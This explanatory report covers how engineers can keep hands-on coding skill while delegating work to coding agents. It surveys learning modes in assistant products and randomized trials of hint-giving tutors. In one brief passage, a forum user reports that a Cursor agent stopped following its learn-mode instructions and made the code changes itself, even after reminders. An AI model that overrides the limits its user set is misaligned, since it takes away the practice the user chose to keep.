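# Practices for preserving hands-on skill while delegating work to coding agents

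## Hands-on skill, delegation, and how a countermeasure is tested

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. Software engineers and machine-learning researchers now delegate a large part of their daily work to these systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company's staff merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. Both companies sell coding agents and produced these figures themselves, and neither is a typical employer.

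People who delegate this much get less practice in hands-on skill, the ability to write, debug and run code or experiments without AI help. Some fear losing that ability or never gaining it, and four countermeasures are in use or under discussion. In a learning mode, an assistant explains, hints or leaves part of the work to the user instead of finishing it. Unassisted practice is work or exercises that a person deliberately does without AI. Explanation rules require people to explain or reproduce what an agent made. An explanation gate is a software check that enforces such a rule by blocking AI-written code until the user has explained it adequately. Under rotation, people spend a period on infrastructure work, running and repairing the systems that everyone else's code depends on.

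### What a coding agent takes over

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes its coding agent as working in a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. In its example, a developer types "fix the failing tests", and the agent might run the tests, read the error output, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. The developer can interrupt at any point, but in automatic permission mode most of these actions go ahead without anyone's approval.

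Each step in that loop used to exercise a skill, such as noticing what an error message leaves out or finding a way through unfamiliar code. Now the developer states the task and judges the result, and judging can be hard. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), by a developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks with more than 20 years of programming experience, gives examples. When one build ran out of memory, the agent raised the memory limit without checking why the build needed so much. In another case, the agent blamed a build's processor settings, but the developer had seen the problem many times and knew the real cause was a folder of libraries compiled for the wrong type of processor. Agents have improved a great deal since March 2025, so these examples are better evidence of what the skill involves than of how often current tools make mistakes.

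In machine-learning research, the comparable case is a training run that goes bad. While a language model trains, engineers watch its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, which should gradually fall. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which the run can resume. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source language models, describes how the largest model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again at nearly the same place. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five failed there. The run got past this point only after a much deeper rollback, to step 196,000. The problem then recurred around step 200,520, and the run restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 fixed it.

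The developers chose not to program a guard against such loops. They treat repeated failure at one step as a signal that an engineer should intervene and decide how far to go back.

That decision takes judgment, because the loss curve shows that something broke but very little about why. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on efficient training, briefly recounts the different remedies earlier teams tried. The team training Google's PaLM model met roughly 20 spikes, and went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch of data that had set off the spike. The team behind Meta's OPT lowered the learning rate, the size of each update to the model, before restarting. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested the skipping remedy and found that it only postponed the next spike. The paper hypothesizes that the instability lies in the model's parameters and the optimizer's state, so dropping data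 doesn't remove the cause. An engineer who had only watched the curve recover would have little reason to suspect this.

Agents are moving into this work too. In *AutoRL* (2026), four agents watch a reinforcement-learning run (its optimization, outputs, evaluation scores and efficiency) and diagnose problems, while separate agents handle research and control the run's execution. *AI Training Manager* (2026) describes a language model that adjusts the learning rate and other settings of a live run within fixed bounds. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours, work that the company estimates would normally take two to three days. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours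 to help researchers troubleshoot experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

### Incidental learning

Two or three days is a long time to spend finding one flag. But during some of that time, engineers used to learn things they hadn't set out to learn, because testing settings by hand also taught them what the harmless ones do.

This is incidental learning, which Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, define as the unintended acquisition of knowledge as a byproduct of effortful problem-solving. In their before-and-after picture, a developer with an error used to search for answers, read explanations, weigh alternative fixes and write one that they could justify, absorbing unfamiliar interfaces and design trade-offs along the way. The same developer now pastes the error into an agent and has a working fix within seconds. The problem goes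 away and so does the occasion for learning. What builds up instead is comprehension debt, the gap between the code a person or team is responsible for and what they understand of it. (Mehra and colleagues prefer "knowledge debt"; other writers say "epistemic debt" or "cognitive debt".)

The mechanism is plausible, but Mehra and colleagues, who work at the consultancy Accenture, have not measured it. They present a prototype that offers developers short lessons while an agent works, but have not yet run user studies. Their case for the loss relies on other people's experiments and on analogies with satellite navigation and spell checkers. Some learning also continues when developers use agents. Senior engineers in *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a study of how developers at different career stages work with agents, thought that AI speeds up learning a new technology, but did not think it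 could replace understanding.

### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Skill atrophy is losing a skill through disuse. Skill formation is learning a new one, and it can fail. In the trade press, The Next Web's *Never-skilling* contrasts "deskilling", in which an expert stops practicing and gets worse, with "never-skilling", in which a novice never gets good.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) treats being a beginner or being experienced as a property of a person in a particular domain at a particular time, so the distinction does not match seniority neatly. A veteran database engineer is a beginner when she first has to train a model. Similarly, the professionals recruited for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) were beginners in the programming library they had to learn.

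The choice of countermeasure depends on whether someone has already learned the skill. Somebody who once knew how to trace a loss spike may need only occasional use to keep the ability, whereas somebody who never learned needs first attempts, mistakes and feedback. In *From Junior to Senior*, junior developers spent 30 minutes debugging an unfamiliar codebase with an agent's help. Most rated their mental investment at 4 out of 5, yet they struggled with confidence and understanding. When asked what they normally do while the agent is working, one said it was time for Instagram. These self-reports from a short session describe how the work felt, but they don't show whether the juniors could have fixed the next bug alone.

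### Assisted and unassisted performance

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while the AI is available, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does it once the AI is gone. Unassisted performance is the test of whether a skill was kept or gained. Psychologists had reason to separate the two long before coding agents existed. An instructor can observe only performance during training, and Soderstrom and Bjork wrote in *Learning versus performance* (2015) that this is often an unreliable index of lasting change. Pan and Bjork (2020) divide lasting change into retention, which is maintaining a skill over weeks, months or years, and transfer, which is the ability to use it in situations that differ from the training.

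Bjork (1999) noted that some training conditions produce rapid improvement during the session but poor retention or transfer afterwards, while others slow the learner down but produce better retention or transfer. Learners can therefore be misled by their own progress. The slower conditions that help later are called desirable difficulties. Having to retrieve something from memory, notice one's own error and correct it feels like a struggle, but often produces more durable learning than smooth practice does. A coding agent removes many of these difficulties by default.

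Delegation also removes many useless difficulties, such as waiting for a cluster to come back up, which is tedious and teaches nobody anything. A useful difficulty must also be one the learner can get through. Fan points to a trial in which novices who received only reflective questions about their work often failed to act on them.

### Fan's framework

Fan gives this distinction a notation that makes it easier to see what a given study has measured.

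- Z is the condition a tool assigns: whether it delivers answers, gives hints, comments on the user's attempt or grades it.
- A is the allocation of thinking that results, in other words which parts of the planning, writing, monitoring, checking and correcting the person actually does.
- Y is the immediate output, such as the code produced or the bug fixed.
- K0 and K1 are the person's unassisted capability before and after a period of use, so K1 − K0 is what the person gained or lost.

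Z influences A but does not determine it. One user can click through hints without thinking, while another can analyze a finished answer line by line.

An invented example shows how Y can rise while K falls. An engineer repairs failed training jobs. In January she spends an afternoon working without AI on ten jobs with planted faults and repairs eight, so K0 = 8. She then starts using an agent that delivers finished fixes (Z). She describes each failure, accepts the patch once the job runs, and leaves the diagnosis and most of the checking to the agent (A). On a dashboard that counts repaired jobs, her output (Y) rises by two thirds, from 12 a week to 20. In July she faces ten new faults of similar difficulty, again without AI, and repairs five, so K1 − K0 = 5 − 8 = −3.

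Even so, the −3 may include changes that the agent didn't cause. Suppose that similar engineers who worked without an agent went from eight repaired jobs to seven over the same months, perhaps because the July faults were a little harder after all. The agent then accounts for −3 − (−1) = −2. Suppose also that a colleague used the same agent but always wrote down his own diagnosis before reading the agent's, and still repaired eight jobs in July. His habit may have protected his skill, or he may be someone who would have stayed sharp anyway. This is the problem of self-selection, in which people who choose a way of working can differ beforehand from people who do not.

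The countermeasures act on different parts of this scheme. A learning mode changes Z, which is expected to change A. Explanation rules leave the writing to the agent but return some of the checking to the person. Unassisted practice takes the tool away for a while. Rotation changes which problems a person works on, but it may do very little for hands-on skill if the person still uses the agent to solve them.

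### Whether the skill is worth keeping

The usual argument for keeping hands-on skill is that supervising agents requires it. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic (2025) used the term "paradox of supervision" for the problem that checking an agent's work takes the coding skills that heavy use of the agent may erode. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure supports the argument only in part, since an intervention may be a deep diagnosis or a one-line clarification of what the researcher wanted.

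Other engineers are unpersuaded. Some in Anthropic's staff study expected their old skills to return if needed, or doubted that coding would go back to the way it was. The trend in the tools gives them some support. Anthropic has found that its staff corrected Claude or took over from it less and less over the past year. In a retrospective check, an automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, all of which good engineers had let through, but it would have missed the rest. The dispute depends on whether only a practiced person would catch the errors that agents still make, and on how fast a lapsed skill comes back.

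### What a convincing test needs

To show that a countermeasure works, researchers should first assign people to it at random. Otherwise self-selection can produce the whole result, as it might for the colleague in the example. Random assignment is limited here because researchers can assign a tool but not thinking. Of the studies Fan reviewed, three randomized Z and none randomized A.

To find out whether a countermeasure preserves skill, a study must test people without AI on tasks that match their work in topic and difficulty. Fan learned this from a failed pilot using the records of 181 university students, who scored far better on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it. The exams also differed from the assignments in format, stakes and timing, so Fan could not attribute the gap to AI.

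The test must come after a delay and include some new problems. A quiz given minutes after the task, like the one Shen and Tamkin used, can detect a failure to learn but is weak evidence about retention. Testing for atrophy requires a longer delay, because an expert's skill needs time to fade, so an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot detect it.

Participants in a test should resemble the people who will use the practice, and there should be enough of them to detect its effect. According to Fan, controlled studies of AI and learning mostly involve students and novices, in groups ranging from a few dozen to about a thousand. AI companies' usage records cover millions of conversations, mostly from skilled workers, but don't measure what those workers can do alone. For a study of students' ordinary AI use, Fan would plan for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which take thousands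 of participants to detect. An engineering team of thirty that tries a new rule for six months will almost certainly be unable to tell from its own test scores whether the rule had any effect.

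## Product documents: what learning modes in coding assistants do

A learning mode is mostly a set of written instructions to a model, and the companies that make these modes document them in some detail. Readers can use the documentation to work out what people are meant to practice in each mode, but it doesn't include data on how many people turn the modes on or whether those who do become better at coding alone.

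### Claude Code's Learning style

Claude Code has a setting called an output style, a set of instructions that goes to the model with every request. The Default style adds nothing. The Learning style keeps Claude's usual software engineering instructions and adds some that hand part of the work back to the user. As Anthropic describes it, a session runs like this:

1. Claude writes the routine parts of the feature itself.
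2. When it reaches a piece with a real design decision, such as error handling or a choice of data structure, it leaves a few lines unwritten and marks the spot in the file with the comment `TODO(human)`.
3. It sends a request that covers what already exists, what the user should write and what to weigh.
4. It stops and waits.
5. The user writes the code and tells Claude.
6. Claude makes one comment on that code and continues the task.

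The user writes only a small share of the code. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* put that share at five to ten lines at a time when the feature launched. In an example from the software company Tessl, Claude builds a Battleship game and leaves the user to write the function that picks the computer's next shot. Claude suggests firing at random, following a pattern or targeting the most likely squares, but doesn't write the code for any of these strategies.

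An invented case from machine learning shows what the user gets to practice. A researcher asks Claude to make a training script go back to its last checkpoint when the loss jumps. Claude writes the code that records recent losses and reloads checkpoints, and leaves this:

```python
def should_roll_back(recent_losses, loss):
    # TODO(human): return True if the run should go back
    pass
```

Its request explains that `recent_losses` holds the last 200 values, and asks the researcher to weigh a fixed limit against a comparison with recent losses. A fixed limit is simple, but loss is normally high at the start of a run, so a limit low enough to catch later spikes would go off immediately. A comparison with recent values avoids that problem but can miss a slow climb, because the values it compares against climb too. The researcher chooses the comparison:

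```python
def should_roll_back(recent_losses, loss):
    if len(recent_losses) < 50:
        return False
    return loss > 3 * median(recent_losses)
```

If the median is 0.9, this rule triggers at any loss above 2.7. Claude might comment that the rule still misses one of the worst failures. When the arithmetic in a run fails, the loss can become NaN ("not a number"). In Python, NaN is never greater than anything, so the function returns `False` and the ruined run continues. Under the Default style, Claude might well have handled this case itself without the researcher noticing that it existed.

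The researcher has practiced making a design decision and writing three lines of code. Claude still found where the check belongs in the script, read the checkpoint code and traced a fault. Debugging is a large part of hands-on skill, but the Learning style has no documented step in which Claude leaves a bug for the user to find.

### The Explanatory style

In the Explanatory style, Claude does the whole task and adds commentary. It would write `should_roll_back` itself, including a check for NaN, and then show a block labeled "Insight" with two or three points. One point might be that it used the median because a single extreme loss can raise the average a lot but barely changes the median. The Learning style also includes these blocks.

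Insights appear in the conversation, not as comments in the file, so a colleague who later opens the script won't see them. The task continues whether or not the researcher reads them. In Fan's notation, both styles change what the tool delivers (Z), but only the Learning style requires some of the user's own thinking (A) before the task can continue.

The user can skip even that wait by switching back to Default with one command, which takes effect from the next message. Claude may also not stop at all, because a style is an instruction to the model and, in Anthropic's words, "nothing enforces it". Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point, for anything that has to happen every time. Styles also don't apply to most subagents, the helper agents that Claude gives parts of a job, so someone who delegates heavily could have the Learning style on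 while subagents write much of the code without it.

### History and setup

Anthropic released both styles on August 14, 2025, according to Claude Fast, an unofficial site that tracks the product's versions. They grew out of a learning mode that the company gave universities that April, in which its chatbot guides students toward an answer. Anthropic's education lead, Drew Bent, told Engadget that the original idea came from conversations with university students, who kept bringing up "brain rot".

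Bent had a somewhat different aim for programmers. He hoped the tools would let any coder become a "really good engineering manager", someone who may not write most of a project's code but can see how it fits together and which parts need work. That is closer to supervising an agent than to working without one. The goal may be sensible, but a mode that achieved it could still leave people unable to code alone.

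A user can turn on the Learning style by typing `/output-style learning`, choosing it from a menu or editing a settings file. The style name is case-sensitive in the file, so entering `learning` instead of `Learning` gives the Default style. The command and the menus save the choice for the current project only.

Anthropic removed the command in version 2.1.91, released around the start of April 2026, according to an earlier version of its *Output styles* documentation. It restored the command in version 2.1.269, some time after the middle of August.

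In September 2025, Anthropic offered only two styles besides Default, and both were educational. It has since added Proactive, in which Claude starts work at once and makes routine decisions without asking. Anthropic (2026) added Concise in August, in which Claude skips the narration and leads with the result. Users can select only one style at a time, so choosing Proactive or Concise means giving up Learning.

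Teams can also fill the gap around debugging by writing their own styles. A custom style could tell Claude to show a failing test, wait for the user's diagnosis and then propose a fix. The style's file should set `keep-coding-instructions` to `true`, because custom styles otherwise drop the standard guidance, such as how to check work. A company could put the style in a plugin (an add-on package), and Anthropic has documented an option that applies the style automatically wherever the plugin is enabled.

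### Comparable modes in other products

Google's Colab, a hosted notebook service for running Python, has the mode closest to everyday machine-learning work. *Introducing Learn Mode* (Shumway and LaPresta, 2026) describes a setting that makes Colab's Gemini assistant give step-by-step guidance and explain concepts instead of writing the code. If a user asks for the rollback check, the assistant should explain what the check needs and leave the user to write all of it. This gives the user more practice than Claude Code's Learning style does, but the user has to do nearly all the work an agent would have done. The instructions are saved in the notebook and shared with it, so a senior researcher could send someone an exercise with Learn Mode already on.

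GitHub documents something similar for its Copilot assistant, but users have to set it up by hand in each repository. The German edition of its guide for learners, *Können Copilot mir dabei helfen, das Programmieren zu erlernen?*, has them create two files. One turns off code suggestions as they type. The other contains instructions for Copilot's chat to act as a tutor and withhold code snippets, even when the user asks for implementation advice. The sample instructions also have Copilot assume the user is a beginner, which an experienced engineer would want to change.

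Agents don't always follow instructions like these. The documentation for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, once included a "Learn" mode as an example of a mode users could create. In *Trouble with using a custom mode for learning*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reports that the mode worked well for a while, but then the agent began to ignore its instructions and make the changes itself, even after reminders. This is one person's experience with a 2025 model, and newer models may follow such instructions more reliably. A reply in another thread, *How does he help you with your studies?*, recommends Cursor's Ask Mode, which explains code but leaves the edits to the user. It also recommends Plan Mode, in which the agent researches the task and writes a plan first but still writes the code afterward.

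OpenAI's *Changelog* for its coding agent, Codex, shows that the documentation menu listed no learning mode in June 2026. People new to a codebase can use a ready-made prompt from OpenAI's *Understand large codebases* to have Codex trace how a request moves through the system, list the main pitfalls and name the files to read next. This gives them an explanation when they ask for one, but no code to write themselves.

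OpenAI put its learning mode in ChatGPT instead. *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a setting in which the chatbot asks guiding questions, gives hints and quizzes the user. OpenAI built it with college students in mind and ran it on written instructions that it could revise quickly, accepting "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It planned to train the behavior into its models later. The current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, still warns that study mode sometimes gives a direct answer. Study mode is unusual because someone other than the user can require it. Administrators of some university workspaces can impose it on ordinary conversations, but not on those in Projects, ChatGPT's folders for longer work.

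The launch announcement also quotes students who tried study mode. One had failed several times to learn sinusoidal positional encodings, which represent each word's position in a sequence for a language model. After three hours with study mode, she understood them well enough "to feel confident". According to research on learning and performance, confidence after a long session is not a reliable sign of learning, and OpenAI reported no test of what she could do without help. It promised to publish more from longer-term studies.

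Google launched a rival, Guided Learning, a week after study mode came out (Heymans, 2025, *Guided Learning in Gemini*). According to Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*, Guided Learning can take a user through debugging faulty code and checks along the way whether they are following.

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, has a Learn mode for infrastructure work in its assistant. An engineer might ask it to teach them to investigate a slow checkout service using the system's measurements and logs. The assistant teaches one concept or action at a time, pauses between steps and asks before it changes anything.

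### SHIELD

All of these modes slow the work down or hand some of it back. SHIELD, the prototype by Mehra and colleagues at Accenture, lets the agent finish at full speed and offers the teaching separately. Its design follows six principles:

- **Contextual:** a lesson concerns the code or trade-off that the developer and the agent have just dealt with.
- **Grounded:** the system chooses lessons from the agent's stated reasoning, including the alternatives it rejected and where it was unsure, as well as from the changed code.
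- **Ambient:** lessons wait in a queue or side panel in the developer's editor, and the developer decides when to open them.
- **Selective:** the system keeps quiet unless it has found something worth teaching, because people learn to ignore frequent prompts.
- **Adaptive:** lessons depend on what this particular developer already knows.
- **Closed-loop:** the system checks whether the developer has understood, and uses the result to choose later lessons.

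Mehra and colleagues illustrate the process with a payment service that sends automatic notifications (webhooks) and has to retry when one fails. A developer asks Claude Code to fix the retries, and the agent replaces a fixed retry rule with exponential backoff and jitter. The wait now grows after each failure and includes a random amount so that many retries don't arrive at once.

As it works, the agent records what it changed, why, what else it considered and how confident it was in a telemetry record. SHIELD picks out the concepts in that record, compares them with a map of what the developer has shown they know, and drops any that are trivial or familiar. In this example, backoff passes the filter, so SHIELD adds a question to the developer's queue asking for the key insight behind the change. The developer answers in their own words. SHIELD judges that they partly understand and writes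 a short lesson on what they missed. When the developer marks the lesson complete, SHIELD asks a follow-up question and updates the map.

The first question matters because a developer may know a concept that is missing from the map but never have had occasion to show it. The opposite error, counting a forgotten concept as known, is harder to catch. SHIELD can build its first map from code the developer wrote without AI, and it treats the concepts in that code as known. That may be wrong for someone worried about skill atrophy. An engineer who wrote good retry logic four years ago may have forgotten how, but the system would tend to skip the subject because of the old code.

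Mehra and colleagues have not yet run a user study. Their only evidence is "promising feedback" from demonstrations to stakeholders inside Accenture, and people can like a demonstration of a teaching tool without learning anything from it.

### How the designs differ

| Design | Who writes the code | Does the work stop? | Is learning checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Learning style | Claude writes most of it, the user a few marked pieces | Yes, at each marked piece | Claude comments on the user's code |
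| Claude Code, Explanatory style | Claude | No | No |
| Colab Learn Mode; Copilot with tutor instructions | The user | The user sets the pace | No documented check |
| ChatGPT study mode | The user, with guidance | Yes, for questions and answers | Questions and quizzes in the chat |
| SHIELD | The agent | No | A question before each lesson and another after it |

SHIELD has the most thorough checks, but they test whether users can explain a concept, which is the wrong test for anyone mainly concerned with hands-on skill. The last question comes just after the lesson, so a developer could explain exponential backoff well that afternoon and still be unable to write it alone a month later. Claude Code's Learning style does have the user produce working code, but it doesn't return to the same problem later to check what the user remembers.

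The designs also differ on whether to interrupt the developer. Mehra and colleagues treat interruption as a drawback because it leads developers to tune the system out, a reasonable worry for people who work with an agent all day. But if people learn by having to retrieve and apply an idea, as the research on desirable difficulties suggests, the pause in Claude Code's Learning style may be what helps them learn. Developers under deadline pressure have good reason to leave SHIELD's questions in the queue indefinitely, an option that an explanation gate would remove.

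## Randomized trials of assistants that hint instead of answering

The closest evidence on learning modes comes from a few trials that randomly varied the assistant's design. Most participants were students solving short exercises, which is very different from supervising an agent in a large codebase.

### School mathematics with GPT-4

The largest school trial took place at a high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. They reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025.

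About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and exam scores both counted toward grades. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups. The first practiced with only their notes and textbook. The second had GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and interface but had much longer instructions.

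An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the instructions for GPT Tutor. It had to ask what the pupil had done so far and where they were stuck before offering any help. Its first hint had to reveal as little as possible, and it could give more only if the pupil still struggled. It was never to give the full solution, even if the pupil asked it to drop that rule. Teachers also supplied the correct solution to every problem, common mistakes, and how to respond to them.

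One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a pupil hadn't started, the tutor was instructed to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If a pupil thought the slope was 2 instead of 2/3, the tutor was to point out that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope directly. The tutor could confirm the right answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, but a pupil who reached it without guidance then had to explain the solution.

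The table gives scores out of 100. The two AI rows add the estimated effect of each tool to the textbook group's average.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Plain chat raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The hinting tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its users' exam scores were statistically indistinguishable from the textbook group's.

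Pupils who used the tutor scored about five points higher on the exam than those who used plain chat. They did not score detectably better than pupils who used a textbook, even though practice scores had more than doubled. A small effect in either direction is still possible, since the margin of error runs from about 9% worse than the textbook group to about 7% better. An engineer who already delegates everything might therefore gain from switching to hints, but these results are no reason for one who still works without AI to start using them.

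The pupils misjudged their own learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

### Why plain chat did harm

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It withheld answers, and it had the correct ones. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it "What is the answer?" Pupils who used GPT Base might have done badly on the exam because it had taught them mistakes.

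The researchers checked this by comparing problems that GPT Base often got wrong with problems it usually got right. Its logical errors lowered practice scores, but the researchers found no evidence that they lowered pupils' scores on the matching exam problems. The chat messages suggested a simpler explanation, that pupils were copying. Pupils with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer, while those with GPT Tutor increasingly tried problems themselves or asked for help with a step.

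Another result, more relevant to people who supervise agents, is that the tool's arithmetic errors and its logic errors reduced practice scores by similar amounts. Pupils at this level know arithmetic fairly well, so they should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. It seems that many pupils didn't make checks they were capable of making. Current models would make far fewer of these mistakes, but their accuracy also makes copying more rewarding.

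The trial's exam came at the end of the same session, so it didn't test retention. Teachers had also prepared a solution and a list of likely mistakes for each problem, which designers of a coding assistant can't do for new bugs.

### Prompts that only ask for reflection

An assistant can also hold back too much. *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) compared directive AI feedback on students' work, which explains explicitly what to improve, with metacognitive feedback, which prompts students to reflect on their own thinking. Fan describes it as a semester-long trial in which 329 students received one kind or the other, or a blend.

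The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high with directive feedback as with purely metacognitive prompts. Feedback that combined the two had the highest revision rate, at 27.5%. Revising doesn't prove that a student learned, since they can accept a correction and forget it, but a student who does nothing after a reflective question has gained little from it either. GitHub's sample tutor instructions tell Copilot to withhold code, so a beginner could also end up doing nothing and learning little.

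Other evidence suggests that withholding answers can backfire. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which learners with weaker skills lost motivation and became more dependent on the system when it withheld direct answers. It also cites work showing that users may get around the restrictions when an unrestricted assistant is available, as one nearly always is at work.

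Students may ignore help that is optional. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) compared ways of building AI feedback into students' work, though without random assignment. When students could choose whether to consult an AI assistant, they did so for only 1.0% of their drafts. When the process showed them a set of suggestions, they selected some for 63.0% of drafts. If users took the optional lessons in Accenture's SHIELD prototype at a rate near 1%, the lessons would have almost no effect.

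### The AI as evaluator

In another approach, the person does the whole task and the AI evaluates the result. Fan summarizes a preregistered trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026), in which 968 adults practiced empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. Their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations across most of the dimensions measured, roughly equivalent to moving from the middle of a group to its 84th percentile.

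That is a very large effect, and part of it may come from how easy the skill is to practice. A person can write an empathic reply in a minute, get comments and try again immediately, whereas one attempt to diagnose a failed training run might take an afternoon. Engineers could still follow the same order by writing down their own diagnosis and having the agent criticize it before it proposes a fix. Claude Code's Learning style does this on a small scale when it comments on the few lines a user has written.

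Feedback on a learner's own attempt also worked well in a study by Wambsganß and colleagues (2025). According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), students improved more with a system that gave dynamic feedback than with two other forms of support.

### Feedback on how people use the assistant

Maier and colleagues let people ask an AI assistant for answers but tried to influence when they did. In August 2026, they had 704 UK adults practice fraction arithmetic and then take a six-question test without AI. Some practiced without AI. The others had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem by default and gave the complete answer only on explicit request.

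The trial tested two additions to that assistant, alone and together. The first gave people written feedback after every exercise. The feedback covered how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice next time, but never how much help to ask for. The second awarded points with no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had asked for nothing more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

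The written feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a complete answer and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about 50%. The researchers found no evidence that the points affected either outcome.

People who had practiced without AI got 65% of the test questions right. Those with the plain assistant got 62%, those who also received feedback got 67%, those who also received points got 58%, and those who received both got 64%. So the feedback improved results among people who had an assistant, bringing them to about the level of people who had practiced without AI. The people who received feedback did get more of the practice exercises right, as the pupils with GPT Tutor had.

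The participants were 39 years old on average, and most had presumably learned fractions at school. Many may therefore have been refreshing an old skill rather than learning a new one, which makes the group more comparable to rusty engineers than ninth-graders are. The feedback would also fit into ordinary work more easily than a refusal to answer. After a week of failed jobs, for example, a coding agent could report that it had diagnosed all but one of them itself. Maier and colleagues did not try this with code, and they tested participants directly after the practice.

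### Trials in programming

Programming has no trial of comparable size. Maier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of coding studies in which generative AI raised productivity during use but had no significant effect on learning. The meta-analysis covers assistants in general and does not establish which design works best.

One option is lead-and-reveal, in which the assistant asks the learner what the next step of a program needs to do and shows the code for that step only after the learner answers. This requires an attempt without leaving the learner stuck. It is less strict than GPT Tutor and requires less of the learner than Claude Code's Learning style, which has users write some code themselves.

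*AI Cosmos* (2026), from a team at Tsinghua University, tested stricter designs in competitive programming, where students write programs to solve algorithm puzzles and an automated judge runs them. The researchers randomly assigned participants, nearly all of them first-year undergraduates, to one of three assistants built on the same model. The first was an unrestricted chat. The second acted as a teacher and could not supply complete solutions. The third, the team's own AI Cosmos platform, had the same restriction but added a workbench where students could write, run and debug code.

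In each of two training sessions, students solved one problem with their assistant, a second with help only if they needed it, and a third on their own. A week later they took a contest-style test with two new problems. Two experts who didn't know which assistant a student had used also judged whether each program showed what the team calls mastery, meaning a substantially complete and correct version of the intended algorithm.

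| Assistant | Complete code available | Average test score (of 100) | Problems mastered (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Yes | 61.5 | 0.76 |
| Teacher | No | 49.8 | 0.50 |
| AI Cosmos with workbench | No | 68.0 | 1.11 |

Students with the teacher assistant, which withheld code, scored lowest, but with only 54 students in the trial, the overall difference in scores could easily be chance (p = 0.20). The clearest result was that students with the workbench mastered more problems than students with the teacher (p = 0.024). Both assistants withheld complete solutions, so withholding can't explain that gap. A likelier explanation is that students with the workbench could run their code and see it fail.

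This trial has limitations besides its size. The team was testing its own product. Some of the 140 students it recruited already knew the material and didn't need the training, but others dropped out, possibly for reasons related to their assistant. The plain-chat students also had to solve every third problem alone before moving on, which may have protected them from the kind of loss seen in Turkey, where pupils had no such step.

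The same team ran a trial with students preparing for a law exam and analyzed results from 111. Scores rose by 15.7 points with plain chat, 18.5 with a model instructed to act as an expert tutor and 22.8 with AI Cosmos. The difference between the instructed tutor and plain chat could have been due to chance, and a retest four weeks later was too small to distinguish the three. Commercial learning modes work in much the same way as the instructed tutor, so this is modest evidence that written instructions may change the conversation more than what people learn.

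### Shipped learning modes remain untested

None of these trials compared a released product's learning mode with its default mode. Fan looked for public evaluations of learning outcomes from any deployed learning mode and found none through mid-2026. In September, Maier and colleagues named ChatGPT's study mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's learning mode as products that take a similar approach to the restricted tutors, but their trial used an assistant they had built.

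The case for these modes therefore relies on an analogy, which is loose for coding agents. GPT Tutor left the whole solution to the pupil, whereas Claude Code's Learning style has Claude write most of the program. Unlike developers, the pupils also couldn't turn off the restrictions, and a teacher and a technician watched to make sure they didn't open anything else.

A company with enough new hires could run a direct test with existing technology. It could randomly assign half of them to start in the Learning style and half in Default, then give everyone a bug to fix without AI two months later.

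### From pupils to experienced engineers

The school results apply best when an engineer is learning something new, because even a senior developer is then a beginner and can copy an answer as easily as a pupil can. Shen and Tamkin's experiment is consistent with this, since professionals learning an unfamiliar library scored lower on a quiz if they had used AI.

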